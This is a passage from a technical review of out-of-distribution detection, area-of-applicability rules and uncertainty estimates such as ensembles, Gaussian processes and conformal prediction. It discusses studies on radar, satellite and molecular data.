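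Li and colleagues defend the original aim of detecting novelty, but argue that most detectors don't measure novelty. A softmax score measures uncertainty about which known label is right. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the classifier is unsure about them even though they are familiar. Softmax scores barely separated these photographs from out-of-distribution images, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Striped textures belong to no ImageNet class, yet the networks were as confident about pictures of them as about familiar photographs.

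Distance in the representation can also fail to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' representations overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because the network had never been trained to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

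Distinguishing novelty from uncertainty is useful in practice because they call for different responses. A photograph that contains both a cat and a truck may need a second label. If the classifier has no class for dogs, a photograph of a dog needs a new one, because every existing class would be wrong, however confident the prediction.

Estimating how common an input is in the training data isn't enough to identify outside inputs either, because doing so also requires some information about the outside inputs. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and outside values follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector based on rarity would flag −3 before 2, because −3 is about twelve times rarer among familiar values. But −3 is almost impossible under the outside distribution. If both sources are equally common, a value of 2 has an 88% chance of coming from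 outside, while a value of −3 has a chance of about 0.03%.

One way to supply that knowledge is to train the network with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The trained network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

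The two papers disagree less than they seem to. When an image belongs to a new class, any answer the classifier gives is wrong, so detecting novelty and detecting errors are the same task. For milder changes, such as images from a different hospital, Li and colleagues would often prefer a model that handles them correctly to one that flags them. The area of applicability shares the goal of Jaeger and colleagues, but its DI measures novelty, so it depends on unfamiliar inputs having larger errors.

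### Clean radar images

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, found a case in which neural networks did not make large errors on most unfamiliar inputs. They trained the networks to recognise ten types of object in simulated radar images. To prepare the networks for real radar images, they added heavy random noise to every training image. They then applied deep nearest neighbours with k = 1 and a cut-off meant to reject only 1% of the noisy simulated images.

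They report detailed results for four of their 50 networks. The detector flagged 48% to 92% of the clean simulated images, which were the same kind of picture without the added noise. The networks still classified 91% to 99% of all the clean images correctly, and did almost as well on the flagged ones, because the objects remained easy to recognise without the noise.

| Network | Noisy simulated: accuracy | Clean simulated: share flagged | Clean simulated: accuracy if flagged | Real: accuracy if not flagged | Real: accuracy if flagged |
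|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 66% | 98% | 76% | 52% |
| B | 94% | 92% | 92% | 85% | 69% |
| C | 94% | 48% | 98% | 83% | 72% |
| D | 96% | 91% | 93% | 92% | 78% |

Rainey and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is not a good proxy for a model's performance. This is true when comparing the datasets, because the detector flagged far more of the clean simulated images than of the real ones (16% to 32%), although the networks were more accurate on the clean images.

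However, the flag was informative within the real images that showed the objects from about the same angle as the training images. All four networks were less accurate on the flagged images, by 10 to 24 percentage points. For 114 real images from a much higher angle, the detector flagged 82% to 96%, and accuracy ranged from 26% to 81% depending on the network. So few images in that set were unflagged that comparing the two groups means little.

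The networks also made more mistakes on the real images that the detector accepted than on the noisy simulated test images, which is a more important problem for an area of applicability. They were wrong on 4% to 6% of the test images and 8% to 24% of the accepted real images. Each network's error rate on the accepted images was between two and more than five times its test error rate. A user who treated the accepted images as the area of applicability would have expected far fewer mistakes. One possible explanation is that real objects differ from simulated ones in ways the representation does not capture, so the relation between representation and class has changed.

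### Satellite images from ten countries

*Area of Applicability for Deep Learning* (Görgen, Heilig and colleagues, 2026) applies Meyer and Pebesma's idea directly to neural networks. The researchers, who include Meyer, presented the work at a geoscience conference in May 2026. They used 480,038 satellite images from ten European countries, with land-cover labels for every pixel.

Their rule has the same form as an OOD detector, but a rejected input gets no prediction at all:

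h(x) = f(x) if s(x) ≤ λ, and no prediction if s(x) > λ

Here f(x) is the network's prediction, s(x) is the distance from the image's representation to its neighbours in the training data, and λ is the cut-off. The rule is judged by two criteria. Preservation means the error on accepted images stays close to the error measured in testing. Separation means the error on rejected images is significantly higher than on accepted ones.

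Preservation is essentially Meyer and Pebesma's definition of the area of applicability. Separation requires more than their definition, which allows predictions outside the area to be accurate. Without separation, a rule that rejected images at random could pass the test whenever the network worked equally well everywhere.

Görgen and colleagues fitted the errors with a statistical model that allowed for differences between countries. The table gives the resulting increases over the tested error, using only the nearest neighbour. The figures for rejected images include the increase of about 9% that accepted images also have. Unlike Euclidean distance, cosine distance depends only on the angle between two representations. It ignores their length, as does the normalisation in deep nearest neighbours.

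| Task | Accepted images, Euclidean | Rejected images, Euclidean | Rejected images, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the types of land cover in an image | 9% | 31% | 58% |
| Estimating several quantities per image | 9% | 54% | 46% |
| Labelling every pixel | 10% | 28% | 42% |

Average error was about 9% higher than the tested error for accepted images and about 30% to 60% higher for rejected images. The rule therefore came close to preserving the tested error, and rejected images had higher errors than accepted ones in all three tasks. The 9% increase is uncertain because the countries differ so much. Its standard error is about 3 percentage points for classifying land cover, and for estimating quantities it is so large that the true increase could be zero.

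Cosine distance nearly doubled the excess error of the rejected images in the first task but reduced it in the second. Using the 200th nearest neighbour instead of the first weakened the separation by 7 percentage points for naming land cover and made no difference for estimating quantities. Removing the less variable directions from the representation helped with the first and third tasks but harmed the second. The effects of these settings were inconsistent, so a modeller with a new task would have to try several versions on data with known outcomes.

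Görgen and colleagues found a better link between distance and error than Rainey and colleagues did, perhaps because their new data differed less from their training data. All their images came from the same satellites and had the same kind of labels, while the radar networks were trained on noisy simulations and applied to clean ones and to real measurements. Görgen and colleagues call for tests on other datasets and tasks, and have released their software as a Python package, seapig.

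### Declining to predict

Returning no prediction is called abstaining, and it helps only if the rejected cases can be handled another way. A stricter cut-off usually lowers the error on the accepted cases but leaves more cases for other methods. For the metal complexes that Janet and colleagues studied, reaching an average error of 3 kcal/mol meant rejecting the network's predictions for about three quarters of the complexes. A chemist can compute the missing energies by a slower method, but someone mapping a flood may have to inspect the rejected images by hand while the flood is still spreading.

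Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues (2025), in *SHRUG-FM*, developed a rule for such cases in networks that map burn scars, floods and landslides from satellite images. They counted a map as a failure if its F1 score fell below 0.6, or below 0.5 for landslides, which are harder to map. By this standard, the networks failed on 33% of burn scar test images, 21% of flood images and 53% of landslide images.

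They consider raw pixels too numerous and not very informative, so they describe each place by properties such as elevation and land cover and check how extreme these are compared with the training data. They also measure a distance in the learned representation and how much several versions of the model disagree. Storing the representations of all the training images would be impractical, so they group these into 64 clusters and keep only the centres. The distance from a new image to the nearest centre, divided by the average distance within that cluster, serves much the same purpose as the DI.

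A small decision tree combines these signals to accept or reject each prediction. It applies at most three tests in a row, so a user can see whether steep terrain or an unusual representation led to a rejection. Combining the signals gave fewer failures among the accepted images than using the network's uncertainty alone.

Unlike Meyer and Pebesma's threshold, the tree learns directly from examples of success and failure, so it can ignore harmless novelty, such as the missing noise in the radar images, if the examples include it. The tree is also limited by the failures in those examples, and a region where the network fails for a new reason may still pass all three questions.

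## Uncertainty estimates inside and outside the area

Many models give an uncertainty with each prediction, such as "100 species, plus or minus 15". A separate area of applicability is needed because this range doesn't always widen enough for unfamiliar inputs. Whether it does depends on the source of error it measures.

### Three sources of error

Suppose a model predicts 100 species at a site and botanists find 80. Part of the difference may be noise, because plots with identical predictors still differ through chance, counting mistakes and unrecorded influences. Statisticians call this noise aleatoric uncertainty. Surveying more plots of the same kind doesn't reduce it, but *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring an additional feature, such as cattle numbers in the earlier grazing example, can.

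Another part may come from having too little data to determine which model is right. With 50 plots, many models fit about equally well, and the modeller has ended up with one of them. This is epistemic uncertainty, and people usually expect it to shrink as the training set grows.

The site may also be unlike any training plot. Some authors call this distributional uncertainty, but they disagree about whether it is a separate source. Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026), in *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations*, list it separately but accept that one can also count it as epistemic. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) classifies it as data uncertainty because it depends on which dataset the modeller chose.

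The label "epistemic" matters mainly because it suggests that more data will reduce the uncertainty. A thousand more lowland plots will reduce a model's uncertainty in the lowlands but may not reduce it on a high plateau. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual definition and the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty can contradict each other. In a constructed example, all the uncertainty is epistemic by that measure, yet no amount of training data reduces it. Young therefore separates epistemic uncertainty that more samples of the same kind can reduce from epistemic uncertainty that can only be reduced by collecting data in a different way.

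Researchers also disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) explains that some define it as disagreement between plausible models and others as distance from well-established data. The most common uncertainty estimate for a random forest, the spread among its trees, fits the first definition, and the dissimilarity index (DI) fits the second.

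### Why the trees can agree far from the data

To illustrate the problem, Meyer and Pebesma train a random forest on a single predictor, x, with no training points beyond x = 1.7. They use quantiles of the individual trees' predictions as a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. Beyond 1.7, the interval stays the same width no matter how far x is from the training data.

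As in the earlier rainfall example, each tree gives the same prediction for all inputs beyond the last training point. If three trees predict 40, 44 and 48 species at 1.8, they predict the same values at 100, while the DI keeps rising.

The spread can also be small in a gap in the middle of the data. Suppose the plots on the left edge of a gap have about 50 species and those on the right edge have about 52. Each tree splits somewhere in the gap, so it predicts either about 50 or about 52 species at any point inside the gap. The standard deviation among the trees is then at most about 1 species, even if the gap is wide and the true number rises to 90 in the middle.

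On the simulated map of Europe, Meyer and Pebesma found that the standard deviation among the predictions of 500 trees had a very different spatial pattern from the true error, whereas the DI followed the error fairly closely. They make the same criticism of quantile regression forests, which derive their intervals from the distribution of training outcomes. They still consider the standard deviation among trees useful for showing where a prediction is sensitive to small changes in the training data.

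A linear regression does give wider intervals further from the centre of the data. The variance of its prediction error is σ²(1 + h), where σ² is the noise variance and h is the leverage, the measure of distance from the centre that chemists use. But the interval is narrowest at the centre even when there are no data there, as in the ring of plots. It is also correct only if the relationship continues as a straight line.

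### Deep ensembles under cloud

The neural networks in an ensemble usually start from different random values. Training pushes their predictions closer together on the training data, but elsewhere they may or may not differ. Young's analysis finds that their disagreement reflects the training procedure more than the epistemic uncertainty. If training always produces the same function, the disagreement is zero even where there is epistemic uncertainty. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) similarly argues that many methods capture only the randomness of training and miss the variation that a different training sample would have caused.

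*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested ensembles on satellite images with simulated clouds. The study fitted new final layers to 16 existing image networks, most of them pretrained, for four classification datasets. Without an ensemble, average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under medium cloud and 15% under the heaviest, and almost every network became overconfident. A network that is 90% confident on average but right only 60% of the time has a calibration gap of 30 percentage points. Under medium cloud, all but one network had a gap of more than 20 points.

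An ensemble of five final layers closed only part of this gap. For one network, Prithvi, it narrowed the gap by 2.6 points under medium cloud but widened it by 2.7 points under the heaviest. Rejecting the least confident 10% of images also stopped improving accuracy as the clouds thickened, because many of the wrong answers had high confidence. The five members shared the same pretrained network, so five networks trained separately from the start might have disagreed more.

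### Gaussian processes and kriging

A Gaussian process treats the outcomes at any set of inputs as a draw from a joint bell-curve distribution in which similar inputs tend to have similar outcomes. Geostatisticians call the method kriging and usually apply it to map coordinates. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the outcomes at two inputs vary together. A common choice is

k(a, b) = s² exp(−d(a, b)² / 2ℓ²)

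where d(a, b) is the distance between the inputs, s² is the variance of the outcome before anyone has collected data, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades. The variance of the estimate at a new input x is

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ kₓ

Here kₓ lists the kernel values between x and each training point, K contains those between all pairs of training points, σₙ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the uncertainty without any data, and the second is how much the training points reduce it.

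The measured outcomes don't appear in this formula. Once the kernel and the noise are fixed, the variance depends only on where the training points lie in relation to x, so a modeller could map it before anyone has counted species. This makes it the statistical measure most similar to the DI.

With one noise-free training point and s² and ℓ both equal to 1, the variance at a distance d from that point is 1 − exp(−d²). This is 0 at the point itself, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. For a new input at a distance of 1, adding a second training point at the same distance on the opposite side lowers the variance from 0.63 to 0.35. The variance therefore reflects both the distance that the DI measures and the number of neighbours that the local point density counts.

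A Gaussian process can also have a separate length scale for each predictor, in which case 1/ℓⱼ serves as the importance weight wⱼ. Software usually estimates the length scales from the outcomes, so the outcomes influence the variance indirectly, as they influence the DI through the weights. The length scales also share a problem with the weights: if rainfall hardly varies in the training data, those data contain little information about its length scale.

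The variance is right only if the kernel correctly describes how the outcome behaves. The kernel above requires the outcome to vary equally quickly everywhere in predictor space, and the usual formula also requires noise of constant size. If the modeller sets ℓ to 2 when it should be 1, the variance at a distance of 1 is 0.22 instead of 0.63. Nobody can check ℓ where there are no data, so this is another form of the earlier problem of the unknown rate of change L.

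Far from all training points, the prediction returns to the overall mean and the variance levels off at s². A site slightly different from the training data can then get almost the same interval as one that is very different. That interval is wide enough if outcomes vary as much in the new environment as in the old one. It is too narrow if, for example, an unsampled rainforest has three times as many species as any training site.

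The computation required also limits the method. With 10,000 training points, K has 100 million entries, and inverting it by the standard method takes eight times as much work when the number of points doubles. Schultz and colleagues give speed as a reason for preferring kernel density, whose other advantages they consider similar to those of Gaussian processes.

Lehmann and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process as the final layer of their networks. It roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but widened the calibration gap on clean images from 4 to about 11 percentage points. They used a linear kernel because a distance-based one had given unstable fits. With a linear kernel, the variance behaves much like leverage and doesn't depend on the nearest training points, so the test provides little evidence about the version described above.

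### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, does without a kernel or a bell curve. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, describe a fast version called split conformal prediction:

1. Set aside part of the data as a calibration set and train the model on the rest.
2. Predict the n calibration points and list the absolute errors from smallest to largest.
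3. Choose the share α of new outcomes that the intervals may miss. Find the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α) in the list, rounded up.
4. Add this error to each new prediction, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the interval.

Suppose the errors at nine calibration plots are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 12 and 20 species, and the intervals should contain the true number 80% of the time. The position in this list is (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth error is 12. A prediction of 100 species therefore gets an interval from 88 to 112.

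If the new site is drawn in the same way as the calibration plots, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, which means it is no larger than 12. A 95% interval would require the tenth smallest calibration error (0.95 × 10 = 9.5, rounded up), but there are only nine, so the method has to return an infinitely wide interval.

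The guarantee requires the calibration points and the new point to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. A poor model has large errors and wide intervals, but the coverage still holds. Plots clustered near roads are not exchangeable with the locations on a map of the whole continent.

Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee holds only on average over all new inputs. If the intervals contain the truth in 95% of familiar cells, which make up nine tenths of a map, and in 45% of the others, the overall coverage is 90%. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that no method can guarantee coverage at every individual input, for every possible distribution, unless its intervals have infinite expected length. The error given for the area of applicability also holds only on average.

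### Weighting for covariate shift

Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to covariate shift. They give each calibration point the weight

w(x) = (density of x among the new inputs) / (density of x among the training inputs)

Suppose two thirds of the training plots are in lowlands and one third in highlands, while on the map the proportions are reversed. A lowland plot gets a weight of (1/3) / (2/3) = 0.5 and a highland plot a weight of 2. The method weights the new site by the same rule and treats its unknown error as infinite. The interval uses the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches 80% of the total.

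Suppose the errors of 7, 12 and 20 in the list above come from highland plots and the other six from lowland ones. For a new highland site, the total weight is 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 2 + 2 = 11, and 80% of that is 8.8. The errors up to 12 have a combined weight of 7, and adding the error of 20 brings it to 9. The interval is therefore the prediction plus or minus 20 species instead of 12, because highland, where the model does badly, makes up a larger share of the map than of the plots.

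Weighting also makes the result less stable. A common approximation for the effective number of calibration points is (Σw)² / Σw², which here gives 81 / 13.5 = 6 instead of 9.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with five predictors. They aimed for 90% coverage and repeated the experiment on 5,000 random splits of the data. The ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of test points without a shift, but only 82.2% after they resampled the test data to create one. With the true weights, coverage rose to 90.8%.

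In practice the weights are unknown, but one can estimate them by training a classifier to tell training inputs from new ones. If it gives an input an 80% probability of being new, the estimated weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, apart from a constant factor that cancels. A map-maker has the predictor values of every cell, so examples of new inputs are plentiful. In the wing experiment, estimated weights gave an average coverage of 91.0%, though the intervals were sometimes much longer when a random forest supplied the weights. Hosni and colleagues report that when Laghuvarapu and colleagues applied weighting to predictions for molecules, it restored only part of the lost coverage, because there were too few structures from the new region of chemistry to describe the shift.

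The method fails for climates that occur on the map but have zero density in the training data, because the denominator of w(x) is then zero. The interval becomes infinite well before the density reaches zero. As the density falls, the new site's share of the total weight approaches 100%, and all of that share is assigned to an infinite error. An 80% interval runs from minus infinity to infinity once the share exceeds 20%. In the example, the nine plots have a combined weight of 9, so this happens at any site with a weight above 2.25. With 900 plots in the same proportions, the limit would be 225.

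The theorem rules such cases out by assuming that new inputs never occur where the training density is zero. The wing experiment met this assumption because the shifted test data were resampled from the same dataset. In about 2% of cases, the random forest still gave an input a 100% probability of being new, so the researchers capped the probability at 99% to avoid infinite weights. On a real map, this cap could produce a finite interval for a site about which the data contain no information.

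*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that the weights must also be known or well approximated, and that the relationship between predictors and outcome must stay the same. If that relationship changes, the calibration errors are misleading no matter how they are weighted.

### Hosni and colleagues' test on molecules

Chemists have used conformal prediction for years, and several studies found that its coverage drops for new kinds of molecule. Hosni and colleagues, from the University of Sheffield and the agrochemical company Syngenta, asked whether an applicability domain can identify the molecules for which this happens. They looked for uncertainty estimates that no longer matched the errors. Higher uncertainty outside the domain was not enough, because an interval that widens just enough to match the larger errors is still reliable.

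They used 45 public datasets and two from Syngenta. In 24 of the public datasets, the task was to predict whether a compound is active in a laboratory test (12 from the Tox21 toxicity programme and 12 from the ChEMBL database). The other 21, also from ChEMBL, had a numerical measure of potency. One Syngenta dataset recorded whether each of about 5,000 compounds takes more than 100 days for half of it to break down in soil. The other recorded how readily about 22,000 compounds dissolve in fat rather than water (logP). In the potency datasets, the test compounds came from chemical clusters left out of training. In all the other datasets, the test compounds were newer than the training compounds.

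The models were random forests. For numerical outcomes, Hosni and colleagues repeated split conformal prediction with 20 random calibration sets and combined the intervals, which they made wider where the trees disagreed more. The intervals were meant to contain 68% of the measured values. For active or inactive compounds, they used Venn-ABERS prediction, which calibrates a lower probability p₀ and an upper probability p₁ that the compound is active. In its basic form it combines them as

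p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

so 0.6 and 0.7 become about 0.64. They used a version that pools five such calibrations.

Their domain rule depends only on chemical structure. For each compound, it takes the average Tanimoto distance to the k = 3 nearest training compounds. It then compares this average with the same quantity for the training compounds themselves:

z = (new compound's average − mean of training averages) / standard deviation of training averages

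A compound is outside if the probability of an average at least as high as its own is 5% or less under a normal distribution, which means a z of about 1.64 or more. If the training averages have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10, a compound with an average of 0.60 has a z of 2 and is outside. The rule resembles the DI with three neighbours but uses no importance weights or cross-validation folds. Hosni and colleagues chose k = 3 after checking on a few datasets that most randomly chosen test compounds fell inside.

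They then compared several measures of quality inside and outside the domain. Each percentage in the table is the share of datasets (for Syngenta, of four time points) in which a measure was worse outside, and each range covers the different measures. The last column counts only differences that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| Data | Compounds outside | Predictions worse outside | Uncertainty estimates worse outside | Significantly worse |
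|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL, active or not | 57–96% | 67–83% | 25–92% | 0–50% |
| Tox21, active or not | 2–4% | 25–100% | 67–100% | 0% |
| ChEMBL, potency | 0–90% | 85–100% | 60–95% | 0–20% |
| Syngenta, soil persistence | 15–39% | 0–75% | 75–100% | 0% |
| Syngenta, logP | 15–39% | 100% | 50–100% | 0–100% |

The uncertainty estimates were usually worse outside the area, but the differences could often have been due to chance. This is unsurprising for Tox21, where only 4 to 20 compounds per test set were outside.

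The clearest results for intervals came from logP. Inside the domain, average coverage exceeded the nominal 68% at two of the four time points and came very close at another. Outside, it never reached 68%. For the potency datasets, average coverage inside the domain never quite reached 68% either, though it came very close in several. Average coverage was lower outside than inside in 75% of cases.

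In one fold of the potency data for COX-2, an enzyme that painkillers target, the RMSE was 26% higher on a test set made of new clusters of molecules than on a random test set (0.93 versus 0.74), but the average interval was only 10% wider. Because the intervals widened too little to match the larger errors, coverage fell from 69% to 61%.

For the 24 datasets with active and inactive compounds, the researchers checked whether predicted probabilities matched observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the compounds given a 70% probability of being active should be active. Predicted probabilities and observed frequencies were positively correlated in 98% of runs inside the domain and 80% outside. R², a stricter measure, was above zero in 74% of runs inside and 39% outside.

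The newest ChEMBL compounds were an exception. On these, the typical gap between stated and observed probabilities was larger outside the domain for only 3 of the 12 datasets. Results also depend heavily on the measure. For one target, this gap was 0.12 on both random and newer test compounds, while R² fell from 0.90 on the random compounds to 0.17 on the newer ones. In the soil data, one measure of how well the model ranked compounds was better outside the domain at all four time points. Hosni and colleagues regard such reversals as chance results. Of all statistically significant differences, 6.8% were reversals, slightly more than the 5.5% of false findings their procedure should allow.

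The evidence for numerical outcomes is weaker than the table suggests, because one of the measures is interval width, and by the researchers' own definition a wider interval outside the domain is not a fault. For the potency datasets, width was the only uncertainty measure that differed significantly after correction. For logP, width differed significantly at all four time points, but coverage did so at only one. The researchers also used 11 of the 45 public datasets to compare domain methods before choosing this one, which may make its results look slightly better than they should.

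### Does a good uncertainty estimate make the boundary redundant?

Some chemists argue that an uncertainty estimate can itself define the applicability domain. A wide interval serves as a warning, like a boundary, but it also gives the likely size of the error and needs no arbitrary cut-off. Gaussian processes and weighted conformal prediction suit this approach best because their intervals widen where there is little nearby data. Curves that estimate error from the DI or the local point density also combine closeness to the training data and expected error in one number.

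Hosni and colleagues consider it unsafe to rely on the uncertainty estimate alone. They refer to a scheme by Hanser and colleagues, in which a chemist first asks whether the model applies to the compound, then whether the prediction is reliable, and only then whether it is clear enough for a decision. Applicability comes first because modellers calibrate uncertainty estimates on data too, and where they had no such data, nobody has checked either the estimate or the prediction.

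An uncertainty estimate can have its own area of applicability, which may be smaller than the model's. Kondylatos, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation*, trained small add-on networks to estimate how uncertain a larger network's representation of an image is. Add-ons trained on ordinary photographs gave unreliable estimates for satellite images, although representations learned from ordinary photographs transferred about as well as those learned from satellite images. Add-ons trained on satellite images worked well in new parts of the world, but did best when the images had a similar resolution to those in training.

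Schultz and colleagues looked for the area where a model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. They divided each prediction error by its stated uncertainty and checked whether the results followed a standard bell curve, as they should if the uncertainties are right. An error of 10 with a stated uncertainty of 5 gives a ratio of 2, which should be rare. By this test, uncertainty estimates were generally worse for groups of materials far from the training data, but the link was not dependable. For diffusion in metals, their density-based measure of distance from the training data separated good from bad uncertainty estimates perfectly for support vector regression but no better than chance for linear regression.

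Checking the boundary first is more important for tree spread, ensembles and ordinary conformal intervals, because none of them is guaranteed to react enough to unfamiliar inputs. It is less important for a Gaussian process with a well-founded kernel, whose variance already includes a measure of distance. But the evidence doesn't justify discarding every prediction outside the area. In the ChEMBL activity data, the domain rule excluded more than half of the newer compounds, yet many of the probabilities for them were still informative. Hosni and colleagues found that, in some of the datasets, leaving the domain harmed the predictions more clearly than it harmed the uncertainty estimates.

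They suggest that a user could treat every prediction outside the domain as having maximum uncertainty, depending on how serious a mistake would be. New measurements are a better solution where someone can get them. In earlier studies they cite, replacing the calibration set with more recently tested compounds restored some or all of the lost coverage, even when those compounds did not come from the same distribution as the test set.

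*Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) provides models for 33 materials properties. It avoids choosing between the two positions by giving each prediction an uncertainty and two flags based on the method of Schultz and colleagues. The first flag shows whether the material is close enough to the training data that the model should predict better than guessing the mean. The second shows whether it is close enough for the stated uncertainty to be credible. A material can fail the first check and pass the second. An engineer would then have a poor prediction with a credible error range, which may be enough to decide whether the material is worth making and measuring.
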